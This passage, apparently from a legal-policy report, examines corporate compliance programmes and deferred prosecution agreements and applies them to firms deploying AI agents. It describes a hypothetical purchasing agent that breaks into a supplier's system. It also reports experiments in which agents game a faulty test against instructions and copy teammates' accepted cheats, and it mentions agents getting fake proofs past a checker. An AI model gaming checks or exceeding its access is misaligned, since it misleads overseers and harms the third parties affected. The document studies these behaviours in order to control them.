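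Studies of several kinds of measure used together found a small but consistent reduction in offending. Across six studies of companies, the correlation between combined measures and lower offending was 0.114, so the measures were associated with about 1.3% of the variation in offending (0.114 squared). The six studies compared companies at a single point in time, so they cannot show that the measures came before the lower offending.

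The same four researchers reached a similar result in a later analysis of 58 studies, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016). Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only single measure with a significant effect on companies, and even that effect was inconsistent. The researchers recommend regular inspections with some education for the industry, alongside other measures. In an evidence map, 3ie, an organisation that assesses research on public policy, expresses high confidence in the earlier review by Simpson and colleagues and low confidence in the later one. The finding about combined measures is plausible, but the second review is not independent confirmation of the first.

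The direct evidence on programmes is less encouraging. McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers (2002), in *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality*, checked companies' programmes for nearly all the elements that the Sentencing Guidelines recommend, and compared the results with the companies' records of breaking US workplace safety law. The elements had no effect on violations, but companies with more of them had more wilful and repeat violations. Managers are likely to know about such violations, so the researchers speculated that some companies were using programmes to hide managers' involvement or reduce the company's liability.

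Other explanations are more innocent. A company may adopt a programme because inspectors have already caught it several times. A written safety rule also helps prove that the company knew about a hazard, so an inspector might record the same violation as wilful there and as careless at a company with no rule.

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec (2003) found only three large studies that had tested the Guidelines' approach, and none showed a deterrent effect. One was the safety study. In another, M. Cash Mathews examined the actions four federal agencies took against 485 corporations between 1973 and 1980 and found little relationship between codes of conduct and violations.

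Research on ethics codes is more favourable, but the results depend on how researchers measure success. Schell-Busey (2009) pooled earlier studies in *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* and found that codes, enforcement and support from top management all had a significant positive effect on ethical decisions and behaviour. But in many studies of codes, researchers ask people what they would do in an imaginary situation, or whether they think codes matter. When Mark Schwartz interviewed 57 employees of four large Canadian companies, they could not give specific examples of a code changing what they did, and some had never consulted theirs.

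Christine Parker and Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about how they complied with competition and consumer law. Many had adopted only parts of a compliance system. Businesses with a formal system tended to manage compliance somewhat better in practice, but managers' values and the resources they committed also mattered. Because the businesses reported on themselves, the survey is better evidence of how they organised compliance than of how often they broke the law.

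*Compliance Management Systems* (2021), a review of research in fields such as the environment, finance and aviation, concludes that companies with certain kinds of system have fewer violations, but that the effects are "rather modest". That seems a fair reading of the evidence as a whole. A programme may help a company whose managers want to obey the law, but nobody has shown that it can make up for managers who don't.

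### Why offences are hard to count

Suppose a company's staff commit 100 offences a year and the company catches 10% of them, so it records 10. A new programme cuts offences to 60 and raises the share caught to 40%, so the company now records 24. Its staff commit 40% fewer offences, but anyone who reads the figures will think the problem has more than doubled. If the company then closed its hotline and stopped its audits, recorded offences would fall because it would catch fewer of them.

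For burglary, researchers can check police records against surveys that ask people about crimes they have suffered. Simpson and colleagues note that the United States has no equivalent survey for corporate crime, and no national database of the offences that come to light. Victims often don't know that a company has cheated them.

Companies also choose their own programmes. If honest managers are keener to adopt one, programmes will look effective even if they do nothing. Programmes will look useless or harmful, even if they help, if companies in trouble adopt them to please prosecutors. Researchers could avoid this bias by assigning programmes to companies at random, but few companies would agree to take part.

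*Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that followed companies over time. Many companies offended occasionally, while others offended often or never. A few frequent offenders can therefore decide the result of a small study, depending on which of the compared groups they fall into. Measured offending rates also depend on the kind of case researchers count, because regulators bring many more cases against companies than criminal prosecutors do.

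Kluin and colleagues suggest looking at the variety of a company's offences as well as the number. A company that keeps breaking one kind of rule may lack expertise in it. If it breaks many kinds, the cause is more likely its culture or structure. The same distinction could help a deployer. If its agents make mistakes only with export licences, correcting their instructions on licences will probably fix the problem. If they also mislead customers and enter other companies' systems, the deployer should look at what it is asking them to achieve.

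### Programmes built for show

Krawiec argues that many companies adopt programmes mainly for appearance. A court can easily see a code of conduct, a training record and a complaints procedure, but it can hardly tell afterwards whether they prevented any offences. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore copy the outward signs of a good programme and continue offending. Honest companies then have to buy the same things, useful or not, because they will look negligent without them. Lawyers and consultants have little reason to object, because they sell compliance services.

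Her best examples come from employment law, where companies can sometimes escape liability for harassment by showing that they took reasonable care to prevent it. In a 2002 case she cites, a federal appeals court accepted this defence from a Tennessee state agency. The agency had a policy against sexual harassment, a complaints procedure that the employee had not used, and a two-hour training session. The court did not require evidence that any of these had reduced harassment.

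William Laufer, a legal scholar who contributed to the 2014 review, compares a compliance programme to insurance. Once a company has bought enough compliance to protect itself, its senior managers have less reason to be careful, and the blame for any offence moves down to junior employees. Similarly, a deployer that buys software to monitor its agents, and then gives them wider access because they are monitored, may end up with more offences than before.

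Defenders of compliance programmes reply that companies can test whether they work but usually measure the wrong things. Hui Chen, who advised the Justice Department on compliance, and Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School made this case in a 2018 article, *Why Compliance Programs Fail*. Companies like to report the share of employees who completed a course, which shows very little about whether the course changed behaviour. A company that trains its sales staff not to give lavish gifts could check whether their expense claims fall afterwards and whether more of them ask for advice.

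*The Criminalization of Compliance* (2017) describes how Intel trained its staff in antitrust law and then tested the programme by imitating an aggressive regulator hunting for evidence against the company. Commentators held the programme up as a model because Intel was avoiding the kind of litigation Microsoft had faced. Then in 2009 the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion over its dealings with computer makers and a retailer. A few years without a lawsuit had not proved that the programme worked, and the fine does not prove that it failed, because European courts later threw out much of the case.

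A compliance professional writing in ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, admits to being hard pressed to find support for the claim that programmes have reduced the corporate crime rate. Some defenders think the demand for proof is misguided. Kaplan's *A 30-Year Experiment in Ethics and Compliance* quotes the compliance lawyer Joe Murphy, who responds to the question of whether compliance works by asking, "does management work?" Companies do need some way of getting their staff to follow the law, but they test their management methods by looking at sales, costs and faults, and they drop the ones that fail.

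Krawiec shows that the law gave credit for programmes without good evidence that they worked, but three studies are too few to show that most are a sham. The sensible response is to give a company credit for the parts of its programme that it has tested, and little for the rest. Arlen's argument about policing implies that companies will resist testing unless the credit outweighs the risk of creating evidence against themselves.

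### Wells Fargo's false accounts

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, had an ethics code, training and a hotline. It also gave branch staff demanding targets for selling more products to existing customers, and urged them to aim for eight per household. Thousands of employees met their targets by opening accounts customers had not asked for, sometimes with forged signatures or false contact details.

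The bank knew about this and dismissed some 5,300 people for it over about five years, roughly 1% of its branch staff each year, but the false accounts continued. In September 2016 regulators and the city of Los Angeles imposed penalties of $185 million. By then, staff might have opened as many as two million accounts without permission. In a $3 billion settlement in 2020, the bank admitted that it had pressured staff to meet unrealistic sales goals from 2002 to 2016.

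The bank dismissed 5,300 employees but kept its sales targets, so the new staff were under the same pressure. Suppose that an employee who misses the target has a 10% chance of losing the job that year, while one who meets it by opening false accounts has a 2% chance of being caught and dismissed. Cheating is the safer choice, and it may also earn a bonus. To make cheating the riskier choice, the bank would have had to catch more than five times as many cheats. Lowering the target would have cost less and removed the reason to cheat. The bank finally dropped its product sales goals for branch staff in autumn 2016.

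The bank should have taken the steady stream of dismissals as a warning. If a few dishonest employees had been the cause, dismissals should have fallen as the bank removed them. A deployer makes the same mistake if it keeps withdrawing misbehaving agents and starts each replacement with the same target.

### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

With AI agents, too, the definition of success can outweigh the written rules. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts of the kind Google tried to penalise in training. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was wrong, so correct code always failed. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted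 as cheating if it wrote code to satisfy the faulty test anyway.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In another experiment, Vaid gave lone agents a sentence saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated. Of 68 agents who worked in teams and did not see this sentence, 4 cheated. The sentence did not permit cheating, and the instructions still prohibited it, but agents learned from the sentence what would count as success, as the bank's staff did from their sales targets.

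Vaid then let agents read a shared file of their teammates' work, in which the system had labelled each piece of code as accepted or rejected. When the file included an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work.

Catching the cheat afterwards only partly reduced copying. When a line in the file stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheat had been penalised, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In a further experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw a cheat in the file also cheated. Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. That is a little too pessimistic about the reviewer, since 34% is far below 94%, though the two figures come from different experiments. However, 34% is still about five times the rate for agents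 working alone.

Vaid gives two explanations. The label may act as permission, and agents often cited it in their written reasoning. Agents can also learn a working method from the file and use it whether or not anyone approved of it. If the second explanation is partly right, a company should remove rejected cheats from the shared file rather than label them and leave them there. Vaid did not test this, but doing so would take little work.

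Warnings worked well if they came early. When the file had no labels, a message from an honest agent in the team's chat cut the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the same kind of warning. Google DeepMind saw something similar in a group of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. According to the technology site tbreak, one agent found a way to get fake proofs past the automatic checker, and the trick cleared the last 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents audited the fakes, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no way to stop it, so a hotline for agents needs to reach someone with the power to act.

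Cheating also spread between neighbours in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six others. There, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating did not always persist, as none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem. Agents that moved on to a new problem within the same conversation were more likely to cheat if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier (70% against 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap almost disappeared (39% against 32%). Starting a new conversation for each task may therefore be a simple and useful precaution.

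One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Deployers should be careful about relying on this result, because Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The choice of model clearly matters, but the ranking of models may change with the task.

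Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem that an honest agent could not pass. A purchasing agent that can lawfully get a decent price may be less inclined to cheat, provided its target is reachable. It may also be wrong to assume that agents copy each other for the reasons people do. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, asks whether theories of crime written for humans will explain what agents do to one another. Vaid's agents did not share the bank clerks' fear of losing their jobs. Still, both cases support checking what the system rewards before adding another rule.

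### What a deployer should measure

Suppose 100 purchasing agents share a record of successful deals. One agent obtains a supplier's confidential prices and gets a large discount, and the software marks the deal as a success because it checks only the price. The deployer should know how many such deals its software accepts, how many agents read about one before somebody withdraws it, and how many of those agents then use the same tactic. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes checks that the agents cannot see. Here, that would mean checking how the agent got its information before the deal enters the record.

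An agent that behaves well alone may behave badly after reading about a colleague's success. Before deployment, the deployer should therefore test it with an honest record, a record of an accepted violation and a record of a rejected one.

The number of violations a company finds means little without an estimate of how many it missed. A deployer can plant 50 known violations in its logs and see how many its reviewers catch. If they catch 30, they are finding about 60%, so if they also find 24 real violations, the true total is probably about 40. Planted cases only cover the kinds of violation someone thought of, so it also helps to have two teams review the same logs independently. If one finds 20 violations, the other finds 30, and 15 appear on both lists, the first team caught half of what the second found. Its 20 are therefore probably about half of the total, which would be about 40.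 The real total is higher if both teams tend to overlook the same violations.

Unlike researchers on corporate crime, deployers can also assign a safeguard at random to half of their agents and compare the two groups, keeping the groups' records separate so that one does not influence the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in violations from 2% of negotiations to 1%, a company would need about 2,300 negotiations in each group. A company whose agents conduct 10,000 a year could finish in six months. It should use simulations to study violations as serious as breaking into a supplier's system, because a prosecutor would view it unfavourably if the company had deliberately left half of its agents without a safeguard.

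A deployer could test the effect of the target in the same way, by asking some agents for a 20% price cut and others for 5%. It could check the agents with the best results especially closely, since Wells Fargo's false accounts looked like good sales figures until someone checked them. If the agents with the lower target commit far fewer violations, the deployer has found a cause it can quickly remove.

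## Using deferred prosecution agreements

Companies rarely run experiments like these on themselves unless someone requires it. Prosecutors can require them through a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), which typically postpones a trial for two or three years while the company changes how it works and lets outsiders check the changes.

### From charge to dismissal

Suppose again that the manufacturer's head of purchasing had switched off the alerts a month before the intrusion. Engineers found the intrusion the next day, but the manufacturer told nobody until FBI agents called two months later. It then cooperated fully. An American agreement would usually go like this:

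1. The two sides negotiate a charge, a statement of facts and a list of promises, and prosecutors file them in court. The manufacturer admits the facts, agrees not to contradict them in public, and gives up its right to a speedy trial.
2. The manufacturer pays a fine, compensates the supplier, repairs its compliance programme and reports on its progress.
3. If prosecutors think it has broken a promise, they hear its explanation and then decide for themselves whether there was a breach. If there was, they can try the manufacturer on the original charge and use its admissions as evidence.
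4. If the term ends without a breach, prosecutors ask the court to dismiss the charge.

A non-prosecution agreement (NPA) contains similar promises without a pending charge. If prosecutors have already charged the company, they move to drop the charge at the start of the agreement instead of the end. Prosecutors can also decline to prosecute, as they did with the insurer Liberty Mutual in August 2025, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Liberty Mutual's Indian subsidiary had paid almost $1.5 million in bribes to officials at six state-owned banks and made nearly $5 million from the resulting business. Liberty Mutual reported the bribery itself, gave up about $4.7 million and paid no fine.

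A company has little reason to sign a deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreement unless prosecutors could plausibly convict it. If nobody at the manufacturer had a guilty mind, its lawyers would probably refuse. But a company that dreads a trial may settle even when the case rests on a doubtful legal theory, such as the theory that its software's knowledge counts as its own. If enough deployers settled, prosecutors could extend the law to AI agents without any court ruling on the theory.

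### What judges can do

British judges have more power over deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) than American judges do. Prosecutors in Britain must persuade a judge at two hearings that a DPA is in the interests of justice and that its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. The judge gives reasons in public. If prosecutors later allege a breach, a judge decides whether it happened. If it did, the judge can either end the DPA or invite the two sides to agree on a remedy.

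American judges have much less say. In its 2026 Boeing ruling, *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit repeated its earlier view that trial judges "lack authority to exercise substantive review over DPAs". Prosecutors need a judge's permission to dismiss a charge, but judges rarely refuse it. A non-prosecution agreement signed before any charge doesn't need to go before a judge.

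British judges approved the first dozen or so agreements that prosecutors brought them, so their review may affect the negotiations more than the outcomes. Prosecutors who must defend an agreement in public have a reason to check that the admitted facts amount to a crime. The British scheme would not currently help with the purchasing agent, because it covers only listed offences, mainly economic ones such as fraud and bribery, and hacking is not among them.

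### Arthur Andersen and the fear of charging

Prosecutors began to use these agreements much more after the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which they had indicted in 2002 for destroying documents about Enron. Many lawyers concluded that a criminal charge could kill a company and put thousands of innocent people out of work.

Gabriel Markoff tested this in a 2013 article that called the corporate death penalty a myth. Markoff looked at publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. This is good evidence that most large companies can survive a conviction, but weaker evidence about the companies prosecutors worry about most, because prosecutors may have offered agreements to those companies and convicted the sturdier ones.

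More recent figures also suggest that the fear is exaggerated. In its *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026), the law firm Gibson Dunn counts 248 corporate guilty pleas among 331 negotiated outcomes from 2022 to 2025, or about three-quarters. It also reports that every settlement of $1 billion or more in those years involved a plea agreement.

Andersen was unusually vulnerable because its business depended on trust. Investors relied on its signature, and a convicted firm could not go on auditing public companies. Most of the manufacturer's customers would probably keep buying its goods. A developer whose customers give its agents passwords and bank access is more like Andersen. Prosecutors should therefore ask how a particular company's customers and licensing authorities would respond, instead of assuming that any charge would destroy it.

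### The March 2026 policy

On 10 March 2026 the Justice Department issued its first corporate enforcement policy covering all criminal cases except antitrust ones, which have their own leniency scheme. If the manufacturer's agent had fixed prices with a rival's agent, that scheme would apply instead. In October the department told prosecutors in its new Fraud Division to follow the department-wide policies, according to MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations*.

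The policy has three parts, which Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* sets out in detail:

| | Who qualifies | Outcome | Length | Fine | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part I | A company that reports itself voluntarily, cooperates fully and repairs the problem in good time, with no aggravating circumstances | Declination | No term | None, but the company gives up its gains and compensates victims | No |
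| Part II | A company that cooperates and repairs, but whose good-faith report did not qualify, or whose case has aggravating circumstances that warrant a criminal resolution | NPA, unless the aggravating circumstances are multiple or particularly egregious | Under three years | 50–75% off the low end of the guidelines range | No |
| Part III | Everyone else | Prosecutors choose | Prosecutors choose | At most 50% off, normally from the low end if the company cooperates and repairs | Possible |

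To count as voluntary, a company's report must reach the Justice Department before the department knows of the offence and before exposure is imminent. Telling only a regulator or a state government generally does not qualify. The company must also report reasonably soon after learning of the offence, and must have had no existing duty to report it. Under that last condition, if Congress required AI deployers to report every serious incident to the department, a company could lose its route to a declination by obeying the law, unless the department changed the policy.

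Under an exception for whistleblowers, a company can still earn a declination if an employee reports an offence both to the company and to the department. The company must report as soon as reasonably practicable, and at most 120 days after the employee's internal report. According to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases “First-Ever” Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), the May 2025 version, which covered only the Criminal Division, set only the 120-day limit. That version also gave a fixed 75% discount in Part II cases, where prosecutors can now choose a figure as low as 50%.

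A company starts with no credit for cooperation. To earn full credit, it must hand over all relevant facts and evidence that are not legally privileged, including evidence about everyone substantially involved. It must also show where its documents came from. For the manufacturer, this means naming the head of purchasing and producing the agent's logs, with proof that nobody has edited them.

Aggravating circumstances include serious or widespread misconduct, severe harm and a criminal record. Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that the involvement of senior executives is no longer one of them. It still raises the culpability score, but the head of purchasing's conduct need not have ruled out a declination if the manufacturer had reported the intrusion promptly. The supplier's $20 million loss might have ruled one out, although prosecutors can decline to charge despite aggravating circumstances.

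Assume that the manufacturer has at least 5,000 employees, that the head of purchasing was in top management, and that it earns no credit for its programme. Full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility would reduce its score from 10 to 8, which gives a range of $32–64 million. The three parts would then produce these results:

| Route | Fine | Fine plus the supplier's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Part I: prompt report | None | $20 million |
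| Part II: report too late to qualify | $8–16 million | $28–36 million |
| Part III: no report, then cooperation | $16–32 million | $36–52 million |

The manufacturer would also have to give up what it saved on parts, which is small by comparison. Because it waited for the FBI, it falls under Part III.

With these figures, a company that stays silent pays less on average than one that reports at once, unless the chance of discovery is above a threshold somewhere between 38% and 56%. This is partly because companies that cooperate only after being caught also get a discount. Prosecutors want that cooperation, but every dollar they take off those companies' fines reduces the incentive to self-report, which fines need to provide.

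### Agreements in 2025 and 2026

Gibson Dunn found 74 corporate resolutions in 2025, down from 104 in 2024 and 83 in 2023. Eight of the 2025 resolutions were deferred prosecution agreements and six were non-prosecution agreements. Those 14 brought in about $1.3 billion, and guilty pleas brought in $3.1 billion. The total for all resolutions was $4.4 billion, down from about $8.5 billion in 2024.

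Paul, Weiss counted far fewer resolutions: 21 guilty pleas, five declinations, five NPAs and three DPAs. The firms evidently searched or counted differently, so comparing years within one firm's figures is safer than mixing the two. By either count, fewer than ten companies signed a DPA. Only six of Gibson Dunn's resolutions cited voluntary disclosure, and those companies did well: four received declinations and two received NPAs.

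The cases reported in 2026 vary widely in size. The Chinese online retailer Alibaba and a US payment processor agreed in June to pay a combined $600 million under NPAs over illegal drugs and pill presses sold on Alibaba's sites, according to *Corporate Convictions Have Plunged Under Trump* (The Intellectualist, 2026). EagleBank and its parent agreed to pay more than $9.7 million and admitted wilfully failing to run an anti-money-laundering programme (Law360, *EagleBank To Pay $9.7M In Latest DOJ Nonprosecution Deal*). Campus Eye Management, a New Jersey optometry practice, became the first healthcare company to win a declination under the new policy (Law360, *DOJ Declines To Charge Optometry Group Under New Policy*).

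The most useful case for judging the policy is Extreme Networks, which received the first Part II agreement in October 2026. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) describes how staff at the company's Russian subsidiary filled 11 orders for networking equipment and services for a missile manufacturer and hid the customer's identity from the company's compliance staff. A whistleblower reported part of this in April 2022. The company was still investigating that October, when a journalist called with more information. It told prosecutors a few days before the article appeared, which was too late for a declination.

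Extreme Networks paid a criminal fine of about $488,000, forfeited the same amount, and paid the Treasury another $1.5 million. In total, it paid about five times its revenue from the sales, which was less than $500,000. Its agreement does not require a monitor, but it lasts three years, and the policy says the term should be shorter than that.

The engineering company Bosch, which got a declination in June, had reported before finishing its internal investigation. A deployer should do the same, because the logs will show an agent's login to a supplier's system on the first day, even if it takes months to work out why the agent broke in.

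### Boeing's two agreements

Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the aviation regulator about changes to a flight-control system. It filed a DPA the same day. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, which included a criminal fine of $243.6 million but went mostly to compensate its airline customers.

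Prosecutors had not consulted the victims' families. A year earlier, the department had told a representative of some of them that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. It later apologised for what it called a miscommunication. In February 2023 Judge Reed O'Connor found that the department had broken the law on victims' rights, but held that he could not change the agreement. The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge that December, partly because it considered the challenge premature.

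The agreement was about to expire in January 2024 when a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight. In May the Department of Justice declared a breach because Boeing had failed to "design, implement, and enforce" a programme against fraud throughout its operations, according to the department's account of the case, *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty. O'Connor rejected the plea deal on 5 December 2024, partly because of its terms for choosing a monitor.

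On 29 May 2025, prosecutors signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing instead of going to trial or negotiating another plea, and then asked Judge O'Connor to dismiss the charge. Fortune (2025) reported that the agreement required Boeing to pay or invest $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety, and let it choose its own compliance consultant in place of an independent monitor. The department said the families of 110 victims either supported a settlement or did not oppose this one, but other families asked O'Connor to refuse the dismissal.

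O'Connor called the objectors' arguments compelling but granted the dismissal on 6 November 2025. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he said case law did not let him block it just because he disagreed about the public interest. He also found no bad faith. Refusing might have achieved little, because the department had already promised not to prosecute.

The families appealed and lost on 31 March 2026. The Fifth Circuit held that the 2021 agreement no longer bound anyone, so there was nothing left to challenge, and that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the families' lawyer complained that the same court had called the challenge too early in 2023 and now called it too late. In May, the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's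 Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

The breach cost Boeing $1.1 billion, a large sum even for an aircraft maker. But the company moved from an agreement with a charge pending to one without, and it avoided the conviction and the monitor that the rejected plea deal would have imposed. Prosecutors may have doubted they could win, because a jury had acquitted the only Boeing employee they tried. Even so, other companies can reasonably conclude that a breach leads to another negotiation.

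### Companies that offend again

In 2021 the deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, said that between 10% and 20% of significant corporate criminal resolutions involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. This doesn't show how many settling companies reoffend, although critics often cite it as proof that agreements don't work. If the same share applied to the 74 resolutions of 2025, 7 to 15 would involve repeat offenders. Gibson Dunn counts 709 DPAs, NPAs and public declinations since 2000, so perhaps 1% or 2% of the companies that had settled came back that year. Others will have reoffended without being caught, and nobody has compared companies that settled with similar ones that went to trial.

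Signing an agreement or reporting its own bribery does not guarantee that a company will comply afterward. The Swedish telecoms company Ericsson signed a DPA over bribery in 2019, broke it by failing to disclose evidence, and pleaded guilty in 2023. The parent of TIGO Guatemala, another telecoms company, reported bribery there in 2015, and the Justice Department closed its investigation in 2018. The department reopened the case in 2020 and found that the bribery had continued during and after the first investigation. TIGO Guatemala received a two-year DPA in November 2025.

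The 2026 policy is stricter about a company's record than the previous policy. Prosecutors may now count any criminal resolution from the past five years, and any criminal resolution for similar misconduct regardless of its age, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026).

Counting prior offenses by company could miss repeat offenses involving the same AI agent. If ten manufacturers buy the same agent and each one's copy breaks into a supplier's system, all ten companies are first offenders. Each might get a lenient agreement without anyone noticing that the same product was involved in all ten offenses. Prosecutors should record the model, its version and its developer in every agreement, and check new cases against those records.

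### Terms for the purchasing agent

The manufacturer's agreement should be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether it is keeping its promises. A two-year DPA might contain these terms:

1. Admitted facts. The company's purchasing agent entered a supplier's system without permission, copied its lowest acceptable prices and disabled its ordering system. The company used the prices in a negotiation. A month earlier, its head of purchasing had seen the agent try to enter another supplier's system, believed that it would probably try again, and switched off the alerts so as not to find out.
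2. Limits on authority. The agent may read suppliers' catalogues, send messages and place orders of up to $50,000. Software must block it from logging in to any system the company does not own, unless a named employee outside the purchasing department approves the login. The same limits apply to every copy, any replacement, and any other agent to which it passes work. The company must give prosecutors 14 days' notice before widening them.
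3. Retained logs. The company keeps every message, login, payment and command, the agent's written reasoning, and every change to its instructions or alerts. An outside firm receives a copy within an hour. Both keep the records until five years after the agreement ends.
4. Incident reports. The company reports any unauthorised entry within 72 hours, whether or not it did harm. Every three months it also reports how many attempts the software blocked.
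5. Test access. A tester acceptable to prosecutors may try the agent in a simulation twice a year without notice, and after every change of model. The tester uses the same instructions and permissions as the working agent. The company must secure any consent it needs from the developer.
6. Breach. The company breaches the agreement if it hides an incident, deletes or alters logs, widens the agent's access without notice, obstructs a test or gives false information. An intrusion that occurs despite the required controls, and that the company reports on time, is not a breach.

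The first term describes what a person knew and did. If it described only an AI system's malfunction, the manufacturer would be admitting to an accident, and prosecutors would have little to use against the company at trial.

The last term is better than a ban on all intrusions, though it may look lenient. Suppose that the manufacturer's agents conduct 10,000 negotiations a year and, even with good controls, break in once in every 10,000. Over two years they would break in twice on average, and the chance of at least one intrusion, which would breach a ban, would be about 86%. Even a careful company would then have a strong reason to hide the evidence. Prosecutors should still be able to demand better controls if the number of intrusions is high or rising.

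Penalties should match the breach. A late report might cost $50,000 a day. If a required control was missing, the manufacturer would suspend every copy of the agent until the tester had checked the repair, and the agreement would run longer. Prosecutors would revive the charge only for concealment or a repeated failure to repair. Boeing's breach depended on the quality of its whole compliance programme, which is much harder to establish than whether somebody deleted a log.

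### Threatening a company the government needs

The threat of reviving the charge deters a company only if it believes prosecutors would follow through. The manufacturer would probably believe it. A developer whose models the government considers vital to national security might not, especially if it had signed the White House Accord beside the president. If convicted, the developer could lose customers, staff and federal contracts, and the government would have harmed a supplier it depends on.

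The nearest American precedent is Boeing, a major defence contractor with which the government settled again after a breach. In a clearer British precedent from 2006, the Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by BAE Systems, Britain's largest defence company, after warnings that the Saudis would stop sharing intelligence on terrorism.

The Justice Department can still take a large technology company to trial. In November 2026, after a three-month trial, a jury convicted China's Huawei and three subsidiaries of sanctions violations, lying to banks, money laundering and stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026). But American officials had spent years trying to keep Huawei's equipment out of telephone networks, so the conviction served their policy,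 and prosecuting an American developer during a race with China would work against it. Public Citizen's *Trump Cancels Enforcement Against Corporate Criminal Defendants* counts 205 corporations against which the administration had cancelled inherited enforcement actions by October 2026. Public Citizen is a persistent critic of the administration, and some of those cases may have been weak, but a developer's lawyers will know about the cancellations when they assess the risk of prosecution.

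A smaller penalty may deter such a developer more than the threat of conviction. Suppose a conviction would cost it $10 billion, but it sees only a 3% chance that prosecutors would seek and win one after a breach. Its expected cost is then $300 million, so a certain penalty of $500 million would deter it more. To make payment nearly certain, the developer could deposit the money when it signs the agreement with an outside trustee, who would pay it out if an independent tester confirmed a breach. Prosecutors could also agree in advance to suspend only the agent that offended. The government would lose much less than if it lost the whole company, so the developer would be more likely to believe the threat.

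Other authorities can still threaten a company with legal action when one government decides not to pursue it. Britain dropped its investigation of BAE in 2006, but in 2010 the company pleaded guilty in the United States to charges that included making false statements, and paid $400 million. California's lawsuit against OpenAI does not need the Justice Department's approval. A federal agreement with an important developer should therefore leave states and foreign prosecutors free to bring their own cases.

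## Appointing and paying an independent monitor

Prosecutors seldom have the time or technical knowledge to check for years whether a company is keeping its promises. They can instead require the company to accept and pay for a monitor, who examines the business, recommends changes and reports back to them. The manufacturer's agreement already provides for a tester and an outside copy of the logs. A monitor would also interview its staff, judge its repairs and find out who really decides what the agent may do.

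### When prosecutors want a monitor

The Justice Department's Criminal Division narrowed its rules on monitors in May 2025. In *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, Galeotti (2025), who headed the division, tells prosecutors to consider four factors, to weigh a monitor's benefits against the cost, and never to impose a monitor as a punishment.

The first is the risk of another crime that would significantly affect US interests. The memorandum's examples include sanctions evasion, foreign bribery and healthcare fraud. They do not include a break-in at a parts supplier, although the list is open-ended. Prosecutors also ask whether a regulator already supervises the company well enough, which might spare a bank, but not the manufacturer, from having a monitor. They consider the state of the compliance programme when the company signs, including whether the people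 responsible have left. Finally, they ask whether the company has tested its new controls long enough to show that they work.

The manufacturer could probably avoid a monitor by dismissing its head of purchasing, hiring outside experts and testing its block on outside logins before it signed. It would need to take all three steps because it lost the March 2026 policy's protection from a monitor by telling nobody about the intrusion. Testing is the hardest condition for most companies to meet, because it may take years to find out whether a new rule about gifts or bribes works. But the manufacturer can test its block thousands of times in a week, so it would have no good excuse for signing without test results.

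### From nomination to release

If prosecutors want a monitor, the company proposes three to five candidates and names its favourite. Prosecutors interview them and can ask for more names. Their choice needs the approval of a committee, the head of the division and the deputy attorney general's office. Candidates must have no recent ties to the company, and the company must promise not to hire the monitor for two years afterwards.

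That promise removes one temptation, but a monitor who wants more of this work is still tempted to be lenient, because a reputation for severity will not help them get onto the next troubled company's shortlist.

The division aims to finish the selection within 60 business days, or about 12 weeks. Somebody should test the manufacturer's agents during that time, because they would conduct around 2,300 negotiations.

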